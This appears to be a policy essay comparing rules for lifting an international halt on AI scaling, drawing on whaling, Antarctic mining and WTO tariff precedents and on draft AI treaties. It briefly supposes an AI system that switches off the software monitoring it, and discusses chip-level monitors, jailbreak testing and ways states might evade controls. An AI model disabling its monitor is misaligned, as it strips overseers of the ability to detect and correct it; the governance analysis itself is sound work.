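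2. From January 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect, any Consultative Party can demand a review conference. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, as long as this includes three quarters of the original 26, or 20 states.
3. That amendment takes effect once three quarters of the current Consultative Parties ratify it, including all of the original 26.

The review makes an amendment much easier to adopt, but bringing it into force remains almost as hard, because each of the original 26 states can still block it by not ratifying. Only the three newer states lose their veto. A conference that wanted to permit mining would also have to agree on binding rules for deciding which projects were acceptable.

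Under Article 25, if an amendment adopted at the conference has not taken effect within three years, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later. For example, if a conference voted to allow mining in 2049 and one of the original 26 refused to ratify, the others could give notice in 2052 and leave in 2054. The clause resolved an American objection to an earlier draft, which would have let a single state keep the ban in place forever.

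This is the protocol's only withdrawal clause, so a state that wants to mine can't use it until at least 20 of the original 26 states have voted for a change. After that vote, a holdout can delay them by about five years. In the earlier bargaining examples, the leader could leave from the start. An AI treaty could copy the Antarctic approach and let members leave only after a large majority had tried and failed to lift the halt.

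The mining ban does not expire in 2048, although many people believe it does. The parties adopted a resolution to correct this misconception in 2016, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that they reaffirmed the ban in Helsinki in 2023. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* mentions public statements by Russia, China and Belarus that suggest some interest in the continent's resources. In January 2023, campaigners in Cape Town protested against the Karpinsky, a Russian survey ship they suspected of looking for oil. Since Article 7 permits scientific research, it can be hard to tell a geological survey from prospecting.

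Still, the ban has faced almost no commercial pressure. Ice about two kilometres thick on average covers nearly all of Antarctica, and companies can get the same minerals more cheaply elsewhere. Nobody has ever run a commercial mine there, so governments had no industry to close and no workers to compensate when they banned mining. We therefore don't know whether the ban would hold if someone found a deposit that was profitable to mine.

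### Digital tariffs

In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise held only until a set date, usually the next ministerial conference, and members could extend it only by consensus. Unlike the whaling and mining bans, it lapsed if members did nothing, and each government regained the right to charge duties.

The Mail & Guardian reported that developing countries worried about losing customs revenue as goods such as books and films went digital, while richer countries wanted certainty for their exporters. Each renewal deadline therefore gave leverage to governments that wanted to tax digital imports, and to any others that wanted something from the United States. India, South Africa and Indonesia often questioned the moratorium as a deadline approached. But for many years members renewed it alongside a second moratorium, which protected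 developing countries from a type of complaint about intellectual property. This gave both sides something to lose if the talks failed, which may help explain why the tariff moratorium lasted 28 years.

The United States wanted to stop bargaining for each renewal, and in November 2025 it proposed making the ban permanent. At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, it was willing to accept an extension to the end of 2030. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says 164 members agreed and Brazil and Turkey blocked the deal. In it, USTR also complains that members could not agree to extend the ban "for longer than two years", which suggests that a shorter renewal was available. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) likewise attributes the stalemate to disagreement over the length of the extension.

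If so, the two sides were partly disagreeing about how soon the next deadline should be. A short renewal would have given Brazil and Turkey another chance to bargain in 2028. The United States may have preferred no agreement to facing the same demands again so soon, especially since it could get much of what it wanted elsewhere.

Its supporters have since tried to rebuild the ban among themselves. At the same conference, 66 members with about 70% of world trade agreed to go ahead with a separate agreement that rules out such duties, according to PwC (2026). No WTO-wide commitment now prevents the other members from imposing them, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). A lapse does not create a tariff by itself, because a government still has to introduce one, and some have promised in other trade deals not to.

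### Comparing the three bans

| | Whaling | Antarctic mining | Digital tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If members do nothing | The ban continues | The ban continues | The ban lapses |
| Votes needed to change this | Three quarters of members voting | All Consultative Parties; from 2048, the original 26 must still all ratify | A consensus to renew |
| Exit | Objection within 90 days, or withdrawal on 30 June of any year | Only if an adopted amendment stalls for three years | Refusing to renew |
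| Value of the banned activity | Small and shrinking | None so far | Customs revenue, of disputed size |
| Did research move votes? | It produced a formula for catch limits, which members never used | The rule requires no scientific finding | Long discussions did not settle the argument over revenue |

The default, meaning whether a ban continues or lapses when states don't agree, probably decided the outcome in two of the three cases. If members had needed a three-quarters vote to renew the whaling moratorium, it would almost certainly have lapsed by 2018, when only 60% of those voting opposed Japan's proposal. If the ban on digital tariffs had continued until there was a consensus to end it, Brazil and Turkey would have had to persuade the other 164 members, including the United States. The Antarctic ban would have survived even if it had needed renewal, because the parties have reaffirmed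 it by consensus.

A rule that makes a ban hard to lift helps it survive, as the reverse veto did for the sanctions on Iraq. But a ban's survival shows only that its opponents lacked the votes to end it. It is poor evidence that states comply, since whale catches rose while the moratorium stood, or that the original reasons for the ban still apply. It is also of little use for judging bans on more valuable activities. Governments are more willing to accept a permanent ban when they have little to lose, so bans that last for decades are disproportionately on things few people want to do.

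The whaling moratorium may have lasted because it was easy to escape. Norway could hunt without ending the ban, so it had less reason to fight for the votes to end it, and Japan eventually left. Such escapes were tolerable because a few hundred whales killed by one country do not cancel out the restraint of the others. If one leading state left a halt on AI scaling and trained a dangerous system, the restraint of the others might achieve nothing. An AI halt would therefore need to be much harder to escape than the whaling ban, which would give states that wanted to scale far more reason to fight over the vote to lift it.

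## What draft AI agreements say about lifting a halt

No government has agreed to a halt on AI scaling, so rules for lifting one exist only in researchers' proposals. Some of the voting clauses described below would keep a ban in force until particular governments agreed to end it, though none uses the term "reverse consensus".

### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither announcement sets a limit on training. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*,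 said the real questions were whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said their countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

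Trump has said that he and Xi will work together on reasonable AI rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced American chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

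### A ban controlled by two governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

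The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the draft's limit by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and can change the compute thresholds, but either council member can veto a change. Both governments must also agree to any amendment to the treaty.

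The ban therefore stands until the two governments agree to loosen it, or at least until neither objects. On a plain reading, if the technical body raised the limit to 10^25 FLOP and China said nothing, the increase would take effect. A government that wanted to keep the old limit would have to veto the increase.

The default is different when the technical body wants to tighten the limit quickly. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. For example, if a new training method made smaller runs dangerous, the director-general could lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, but it would return to 10^24 after 30 days unless both governments accepted the change. Scher and colleagues want major changes to be reviewed carefully, partly because overzealous officials might otherwise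 impose misguided restrictions.

A fixed limit on training computation becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a system that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Either government could then weaken the halt just by refusing to lower the limit. The draft also bans research into better training methods, which should slow this decline, but its commentary says some progress may be impossible to stop.

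Countries outside the council have no vote on these decisions. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council does not have to do what they ask. This avoids the holdout problem, since nobody has to offer indifferent states something for their votes. Scher and colleagues say they limited the number of decision-makers to keep the agreement flexible. But a small country outside the council that feared scaling could not stop the United States and China from resuming it. The council can admit new members, and each would gain a veto.

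The two governments must also agree on who runs the technical body. Either could leave the post empty by withholding agreement, as with the WTO's Appellate Body. The ban would continue, but nobody could tighten it in an emergency.

### A council that votes by majority

Another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that argues for a global ban on superintelligence. The draft shares much of its wording and all its main compute thresholds with the MIRI agreement, but has very different voting rules.

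The treaty's council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which have no veto on it, and ten elected states. Its agency proposes changes to the thresholds, and the council decides by a majority of members present and voting. Emergency changes again last 30 days without approval, but a majority can then keep them in place.

The two drafts can therefore produce opposite results from the same disagreement. If the agency lowers the limit in an emergency and only the United States objects, the lower limit lapses under the MIRI draft but stays in force under the book's draft. If the agency proposes a higher limit and only China objects, the old limit stays in force under the MIRI draft, but the increase takes effect under the book's.

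Under the book's draft, raising the limit takes eight votes if all 15 members vote, but only six if ten attend, the minimum for a valid meeting. An exception for a particular activity, such as training medical AI, takes two thirds of the council, or ten votes. It would be easier to raise the limit for everyone than to make one exception. This may be an oversight, since the drafters say they are not well versed in international law. They require an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article, but don't say how large an increase in the limit would count as one.

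Amendments are much harder to pass, because all parties have to accept them. If the council recommends an amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days, which is the same kind of silence procedure that NATO and the OSCE use. Without the council's recommendation, every state apparently has to accept the amendment explicitly, so a government could keep the ban in place by doing nothing.

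A training run can also proceed without the agency's explicit approval. A developer's government must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. But the agency can extend its review as often as it likes, so this default only protects developers when the agency fails to act.

### Leaving the agreement

Both draft agreements would last indefinitely. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During those 12 months, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it leaves, the remaining members may impose sanctions, sabotage its AI projects or, as a last resort, attack its data centres if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

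If these exit clauses worked, a leading state would gain nothing by leaving and might even lose, which would strengthen any cautious government that held a veto. But a country leaving to scale up AI has little reason to disable its own chips first, and few governments would dare to attack data centres in the United States or China. The clauses would probably constrain smaller countries much more than those two.

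### An agreement that ends after five years

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes weaker enforcement. In this scenario, China and the members of NATO sign an agreement to limit training computation, but none of them can force the others to comply, and a state that cheats mainly loses its reputation.

Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out "relaxation conditions", which are tests that must be passed before the compute limit rises. Finke would raise the limit in a series of gradual steps instead of ending the halt with a single vote. The signatories would have to accept the conditions, and if they could not agree on any, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

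Finke does not say what happens if the signatories also fail to agree on an extension, but the five-year limit would presumably apply and the agreement would end. States that wanted to scale could then reject every set of conditions and wait for the agreement to end. Any one of the 33 signatories might be able to do this. Finke suggests that drafters could instead let a chosen group of signatories decide. Finke also warns that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse can use the time to prepare for faster development afterwards.

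A state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider overtake the signatories before they could respond. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

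The table compares the three proposals.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The ban continues; an emergency tightening lapses after 30 days | The ban continues; an emergency tightening lapses after 30 days | The agreement apparently ends after five years |
| Votes needed to raise the limit | No veto by either the United States or China | A majority of the council | The signatories must first agree on conditions |
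| Votes needed to change the treaty | Both council members | All parties, with silence counting as assent if the council recommends the change | Not specified |
| Recommending body | Coalition Technical Body | Technical Secretariat | A new organisation that proposes conditions |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling chips | 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling chips | 4 months' notice |

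If an agreement had no rule for ending a halt, ending it would still require something close to unanimity. Finke quotes the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which says that a treaty can end under its own terms or "by consent of all the parties". By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, allowed any one signatory to end the whole agreement from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so.

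### Rules built into the chips

The proposals so far rely on governments to enforce their decisions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine chips that could enforce some rules themselves. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip and can stop it from breaking the rules.

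Governments would need to agree on the rules and update them. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring a consensus of designated approvers, which protects against abuse, or alternatively a supermajority. They also propose that updates have limited lifetimes, with baseline rules as a fallback.

If the baseline barred large training runs, permission to scale would expire whenever governments failed to renew it, and the chips themselves would enforce the halt. If the baseline allowed large runs, a failure to agree would end the halt. Governments would therefore have good reason to bargain hard over the baseline before anyone made the chips.

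One possible hardware design would give each of two rival blocs a veto. If the blocs did not trust each other's processors, each chip could contain one from each bloc and lock down whenever the two outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this as a protection against hidden flaws, not as a voting system, but a bloc that controlled its processor's output could presumably use it to stop the other bloc's chips. They also warn that deliberate flaws in a processor might let one bloc restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. The design would not control powerful chips that already exist without such processors, so governments would still have to find and monitor those.

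### When would it be safe to resume?

The voting rules determine who can lift a halt, but governments would also need to decide when to lift it. In October 2025 a public statement, which tens of thousands of people soon signed, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

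Scher and colleagues list more specific conditions that governments might adopt:

- researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend
- experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
- governments have created a cautious, globally monitored AI development project.

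They add that leaders may also want solutions to problems such as mass unemployment and concentrated power. But their draft's voting clauses let either council member block a change without showing that a condition is unmet. The United States or China could keep the ban for some other reason, much as American officials in the 1990s suggested that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions on Iraq.

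Writing the conditions into the treaty would make this harder to do openly, but Finke shows that good conditions are hard to write. A fixed date is easy to check, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and society's readiness is a better guide to the risk, but governments could argue for years about whether there had been enough. They could instead count harmful AI incidents, but a group that wanted the halt to continue might cause some deliberately, and a period without incidents from today's systems would not prove that larger ones were safe. If the halt could end only once a global AI project existed and a particular country had joined it, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

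Even a demanding safety test can give false reassurance. Finke describes one in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system. They often succeeded on individual requests, but nobody found a way to get harmful answers to all ten requests. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If a treaty had raised the compute limit after the first result, it would have relied on a protection that soon failed when more people tested it.

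Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they see and how to address them. For now, Finke expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

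## Should a halt on AI scaling stand until every state votes to lift it?

The winner of a WTO dispute can let the ruling drop, and the loser can keep its illegal tariff and accept retaliation. A halt on AI scaling would have no winner and no such way out. Even if 29 of 30 member states stopped believing in the halt, the thirtieth could keep it in force for all of them.

In trade disputes, reverse consensus lets a ruling take effect without the loser's consent and makes it almost impossible to overturn. Both effects help the winner, so trade negotiators had little reason to separate them. An AI agreement could separate them by letting a halt start automatically on an agency's advice and letting states end it without a unanimous vote.

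### One failed test under three rules

Suppose 30 states, including the United States and China, have joined an agreement under which a technical agency tests the most advanced AI systems. In one test, a new American system switches off the software that monitors it. The agency suspects that other developers' methods would produce the same fault and recommends a halt on all training above a compute threshold.

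Under an approval rule, the recommendation has no effect until members adopt it by positive consensus. The United States objects, so there is no halt. If the agreement required a two-thirds vote instead, any 11 states could block the halt by objecting or not answering.

Under a unanimity rule, the halt starts at once and ends only when all 30 states vote to lift it.

Under a falling threshold, the halt also starts at once, and during the first 90 days only a unanimous vote can end it. The number of votes needed to end it then falls to 27 on day 91, 24 on day 181, and 20, or two thirds, on day 271.

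On day 120 the agency confirms that the developer has fixed the fault, and 24 states vote to resume. Of the other six, three want longer tests, two don't answer, and one wants a trade concession. The table shows who decides at each stage.

| Stage | Approval rule | Unanimity rule | Falling threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the test fails | The United States blocks the halt | The agency starts the halt | The agency starts the halt |
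| Days 1 to 90 | Developers decide whether to keep training | Any one state can prolong the halt | Any one state can prolong the halt |
| Day 120: 24 states want to resume | There is no halt to lift | Any one of the other six prolongs the halt | It takes four states to prolong the halt, and six do |
| Day 181 | There is no halt to lift | Any one of the six still prolongs the halt | The 24 states end the halt |
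| From day 271 | There is no halt to lift | Any one state can prolong the halt | It takes 11 states to prolong the halt |

The falling threshold works well in this case. The three states that wanted longer tests got two more months, and the state that wanted a concession could not keep the halt in place indefinitely.

The falling threshold works badly if nobody fixes the fault. By day 271, 20 governments may be tired of the halt and vote to resume anyway, whereas under the unanimity rule a single careful government could stop them. So the rule is safe only if at least 11 states would still take an unfixed fault seriously after nine months. The numbers are also arbitrary. Nobody has evidence that 90 days is better than 60 or 180, although the first period should at least be long enough for the agency to repeat its tests.

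### Who would gain power under the unanimity rule

No AI body has used such a rule, so claims about how governments would use their votes are inferences from bargaining theory and from cases such as sanctions and whaling. There is better evidence about what each government could bargain with.

**The United States** would give up the most. Finke cites an estimate that American AI systems are about seven months ahead of China's. A halt would therefore stop the leader, and 29 other governments would each have to agree before it could resume scaling. In return, the United States could veto any Chinese return to scaling, which might appeal to a government that expected its lead to shrink. But the United States can already slow China on its own by restricting chip exports, and President Trump opposes global AI regulation.

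Export controls have limits, however. Security researcher Muhammad Amir points out in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing the kind of chip the American controls were meant to block within a year of their tightening. The less the controls work, the more a veto over Chinese scaling would be worth to the United States.

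China could keep the United States, its main rival, from scaling by refusing to vote to lift the halt. It would probably ask for better access to chips in return for voting to lift it. The United States already sells China some advanced chips under licence, such as Nvidia's H200, according to VOA, so it could offer more licences. But a halt might also keep China in second place, in which case the United States could refuse to lift it. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to seek guarantees about the balance of power while they still have military and economic leverage. A veto over scaling would be one such guarantee.

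**States that control chip supply** have leverage even without a vote. The most advanced chipmaking machines come only from the Dutch company ASML, which buys its mirrors only from the German company Zeiss, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. The Netherlands could make a halt much harder to break by stopping sales, or weaken it by continuing them. A veto over lifting the halt would add formal power, but the Dutch government would also have to weigh its fear of AI against ASML's revenue. The government took a position on oversight in September 2026, when it published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

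Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might get no vote, because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest it could declare itself bound by an AI agreement without joining, much as it accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the unanimity rule, any one of 30 other governments could then prolong a halt that Taiwan had to honour but could not vote to end.

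**States without frontier developers** would gain the most compared with their present position, in which they have to act as a group. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. No single one of them could put much pressure on an American company that way, whereas a veto would let each of them act alone.

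Many of these states have a stake because a dangerous system could harm their citizens, even though they earn little from building AI. But their vetoes would matter much less if the leading developers stayed outside the agreement. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

**The technical agency** would decide when a halt starts, knowing it might not be able to end it. Governments would therefore try to influence the agency before it makes a recommendation, as they have with the European Commission over deficit fines. The agency would also have to choose how cautious to be on behalf of states that disagree. Finke notes that an expert council might be more or less cautious than the governments that appointed it, or might worry more about extinction when those governments worry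 more about unemployment. No such agency exists yet. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a framework with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

**AI companies** would have no vote but plenty of reasons to lobby. A company that wanted to resume scaling would need the support of every government, while a single government could keep the halt in place for a company that benefited from it. Some companies may well benefit, because a halt on training leaves existing systems on sale. The company with the best system when the halt began could keep selling it without fear that a rival would train a better one. Companies that had fallen behind, and makers of chips for training, would want the halt lifted. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI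 and SpaceX have already urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

### Fear, rivalry and payment

A state might vote to keep a halt because it fears the technology, wants to slow a rival, or wants to be paid. These votes count the same, but the states would react differently to new evidence and new offers.

| Reason for voting no | Reaction to good evidence of safety | What might win its vote |
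|---|---|---|
| Fear of the technology | It becomes more willing to resume | Tests, safeguards and a way to restart the halt quickly |
| Slowing a rival | It finds a new objection | A share of the technology, or a limit on the rival |
| Payment | It makes no difference | Money, or a concession on something else |

Drafters could use these differences by requiring every state that votes no to name the danger it sees and the test result that would change its mind. If the agency later produced that result, the state would have to switch its vote or explain publicly why the test was no longer enough.

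This would embarrass some holdouts but probably not stop them. A state that wanted money could ask for a test that nobody knew how to run, then drop the demand once it had been paid. A government might also sincerely think that scaling is dangerous and enjoy watching a rival lose its lead, and its own officials might not know which reason mattered more. So it would be risky to let the agency throw out votes it considered insincere, and the agency would then decide both when a halt starts and whose objections count.

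### The case for requiring every vote

Supporters of the unanimity rule can point out that delay under an approval rule favours the developer, because training continues while governments argue and a company that expects a halt has a reason to hurry. Training a system well beyond today's frontier would take months or years, according to Mint, and diplomats can easily spend that long on a disputed text.

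This is a good reason to start a halt automatically, but it has no bearing on how many votes should end one, because once a halt is in force, delay helps whoever wants it to continue.

Some harms from AI could also be impossible to undo. Developers have already published the parameters of many capable systems, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now prevent people from using them. If states wrongly resumed scaling and a developer published a dangerous system, they could not recall it with a new vote, but if they wrongly kept a halt, they could lift it the next year. Barnett and Scher argue on similar grounds in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for a halt until researchers have justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this might take decades.

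A long halt does permanent damage too. If larger systems would have helped scientists find a treatment ten years earlier, patients will have died waiting for it. Barnett and Scher themselves list slower benefits among the drawbacks of a halt, and rate the risk that it would lock in a bad political order as medium. But someone who thinks that resuming could kill everyone will reasonably consider these harms small in comparison.

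A better reply is that unanimity adds little safety if every government relies on the same agency's tests, as in the earlier voting examples. In that case, a second set of tests could protect members more than raising the threshold from 20 votes to 30.

The unanimity rule also takes away the halted state's veto. In the example, the United States could block the halt under the approval rule by objecting, and it loses this power once the halt starts by default. But it would also lose it under a two-thirds override, because it would need 19 other votes to lift the halt, and any state would struggle to get those for a system that had just disabled its own monitor.

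Another argument is about consent. Aarne and Petrie consider chips that would stop working for AI development unless every approving government kept renewing permission. They note that this could be seen as desirable, because AI could affect the survival of all humanity and so should proceed only if all the major stakeholders agree. Many people would find this fair, since a state that will share the danger arguably ought to have a say.

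However, the unanimity rule requires every state's consent to lift the halt but not to continue it, even if a long halt would harm some states, perhaps because they hoped that AI would make up for a shortage of doctors. Aarne and Petrie also had a small group of major powers or blocs in mind. Each government in such a group would have a large stake in the decision, whereas many would have almost no stake if 30 or 190 states held vetoes.

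### The case against

The most familiar objection is that holdouts could sell their votes. Aarne and Petrie mention the possible defence that states could use this leverage to demand a fair share of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety. Some probably would, but the rule doesn't limit them to such demands, and a government could instead ask for something unrelated to AI, such as fishing rights.

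Exit is a more serious problem, because the states with the most reason to leave would also do the most damage by leaving. Finke warns that if an agreement leaves governments too little control over their own affairs, one of them is more likely to violate it. Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful. They modelled two rival blocs that can each keep an agreement or restart the race. They found that a perceived chance of catastrophe as low as 10% could keep both in the agreement, provided that neither valued winning much more than the existing balance of power and that the first to defect was not almost sure to win.

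This result depends on the states continuing to fear a catastrophe, and a unanimity rule could keep a halt in force after they stop fearing one. Suppose a bloc values the existing balance at 1, winning at 1.5, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1, and has a 75% chance of winning if it defects first and the race does not end in catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, so it stays in the agreement. If safety research reduces that chance to 1%, defecting is worth about 1.10, so it leaves. With these numbers, the agreement holds only while the perceived chance of catastrophe is above about 6%. Members could avoid this temptation by lifting the halt once it becomes unnecessary, but not if a single state can prolong it.

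Supporters might answer that a state cannot easily leave, because it needs other countries' machines and materials to make advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that a state leaving an agreement built into the chips would have to replace them gradually, giving the others time to react. This answer is reasonable for a halt of a few years, but over a decade or more, a government that felt trapped would have a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

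Some work could also continue in secret. Mint accepts that a single computer training a small system may be impossible to detect. Going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips, and a cheat would have to convince everyone for months that they were doing something else. Amir is less optimistic and argues that inspectors cannot examine an AI system the way they examine a reactor.

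Whoever is right about detection, a state that cheats successfully gains more under the unanimity rule. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to approve any change to the rules for everyone else. Under a unanimity rule, a state that was secretly scaling could likewise vote to keep its rivals halted, and it would look cautious for doing so. Once the threshold had fallen to two thirds, it would need ten other states to vote with it or not vote.

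The agency might be too timid to recommend a halt that it could not be sure of ending, or a government that wanted to hold back its rivals might capture it. Every rule needs a competent agency, but under the approval rule a bad recommendation is only advice, and under the falling threshold 20 states can correct it within nine months. Under the unanimity rule, a mistaken halt lasts until every state votes to lift it.

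Finally, a halt can remain in force after the reason for it has gone. The sanctions on Iraq continued after its weapons stockpiles, one of the reasons for them, no longer existed. How much this risk matters for AI depends on why the halt began. If the agency found a fault in one kind of system, developers might fix it in months, and a permanent halt would make little sense. If governments believed, as Barnett and Scher do, that nobody yet knows how to control superhuman AI, the reason might last for decades, and a threshold that fell after nine months could end the halt far too soon.

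Imposing a short halt and stopping AI scaling for a generation look like different decisions. An agency is well placed to judge whether a system has failed a test, and states can sensibly let it impose a short halt when one has. Whether to stop scaling for a generation is a political question, and a halt that long would depend on governments that had chosen it. The whaling and Antarctic bans last indefinitely, but governments voted for them or signed them. A default that turned a short technical halt into an indefinite one would do so without their agreement, and governments that foresaw this might never join. The case for requiring every state's vote to end a halt is therefore weak, even though the case for starting one automatically is strong.

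### Repairs and their costs

The treaty could bar states from voting if they have a direct interest in the outcome. This works for a chemical weapons inspection, where only the accuser and the accused have an obvious interest. In a vote on scaling, the state whose developer failed the test would gain from resuming, its rivals from the halt, and chip exporters from sales. Barring all of them would leave the decision to the states with the least at stake and the least ability to enforce it. If the treaty barred only the developer's state, 29 others would keep their vetoes. Either way, the United States or China might refuse to obey a decision it had no part in.

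A narrower halt would burden states less, so they would have less to gain by refusing to lift it until they won concessions. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that vetoes work best at specific decision points. Nuclear controls restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry, and ethics boards can stop an experiment without banning research on the subject. For AI, the decision point might be the start of a large training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues already lets its technical body pause one run, or one class of runs, until it considers them safe.

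In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way to enforce a similar distinction. Nautilus describes their plan, under which factories would switch from making chips that can train new systems to making chips that can only run existing ones. Companies could keep selling AI services during a pause of perhaps ten years. That would reduce the harm from a halt, though it might also prolong an unnecessary one by making it easier to tolerate.

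A narrow halt may leave some dangers uncovered. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable systems, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and said that rival systems had the same vulnerability. A halt on one developer would not remove a fault that its competitors shared. Developers could also redesign their training to fall just outside a narrow definition.

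A fixed expiry date would stop a single state from prolonging the halt, but states that wanted to scale could wait for it. Finke adds that outside interests could concentrate their lobbying around that date. A falling threshold reduces this problem because somebody would still have to assemble 20 votes to end the halt.

Chips that enforce the rules would need a different arrangement, since they could lock down if their permission to operate lapsed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority of the approving governments could extend the current rules when they can't all agree on new ones. That would stop one government from shutting down everyone's chips. But with only three approvers, any two could still refuse the extension and make demands of the third.

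The rules could require the agency to repeat its technical tests every 90 days and publish the results. The threshold could stop falling if the agency found that the danger remained, or drop at once if it found that the danger had passed. This would fix the worst weakness of a falling threshold, which is that governments tired of the halt can vote to resume scaling before the fault is fixed.

It would also give the agency more power. Officials are usually reluctant to announce that their last recommendation was mistaken, so a separate team would have to do the review, but a second team of experts who can test frontier systems would be expensive and hard to find. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*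 (2026). The panel could perhaps review the agency's reasoning, but reading the evidence would not replace running the tests. Some tests might also need large training runs. Mint suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" for chips that can train AI, but states would then have to agree on who controls the most powerful computers still allowed to train it.

**Appointments that no state can block** The United States stopped WTO appeals by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, and an AI agency could lose its leadership in the same way. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese governments jointly choose the agency's head for a four-year term, renewable once, and can jointly recall them. A head who wants a second term would have to avoid offending either government. The two governments also fund the agency's regular budget.

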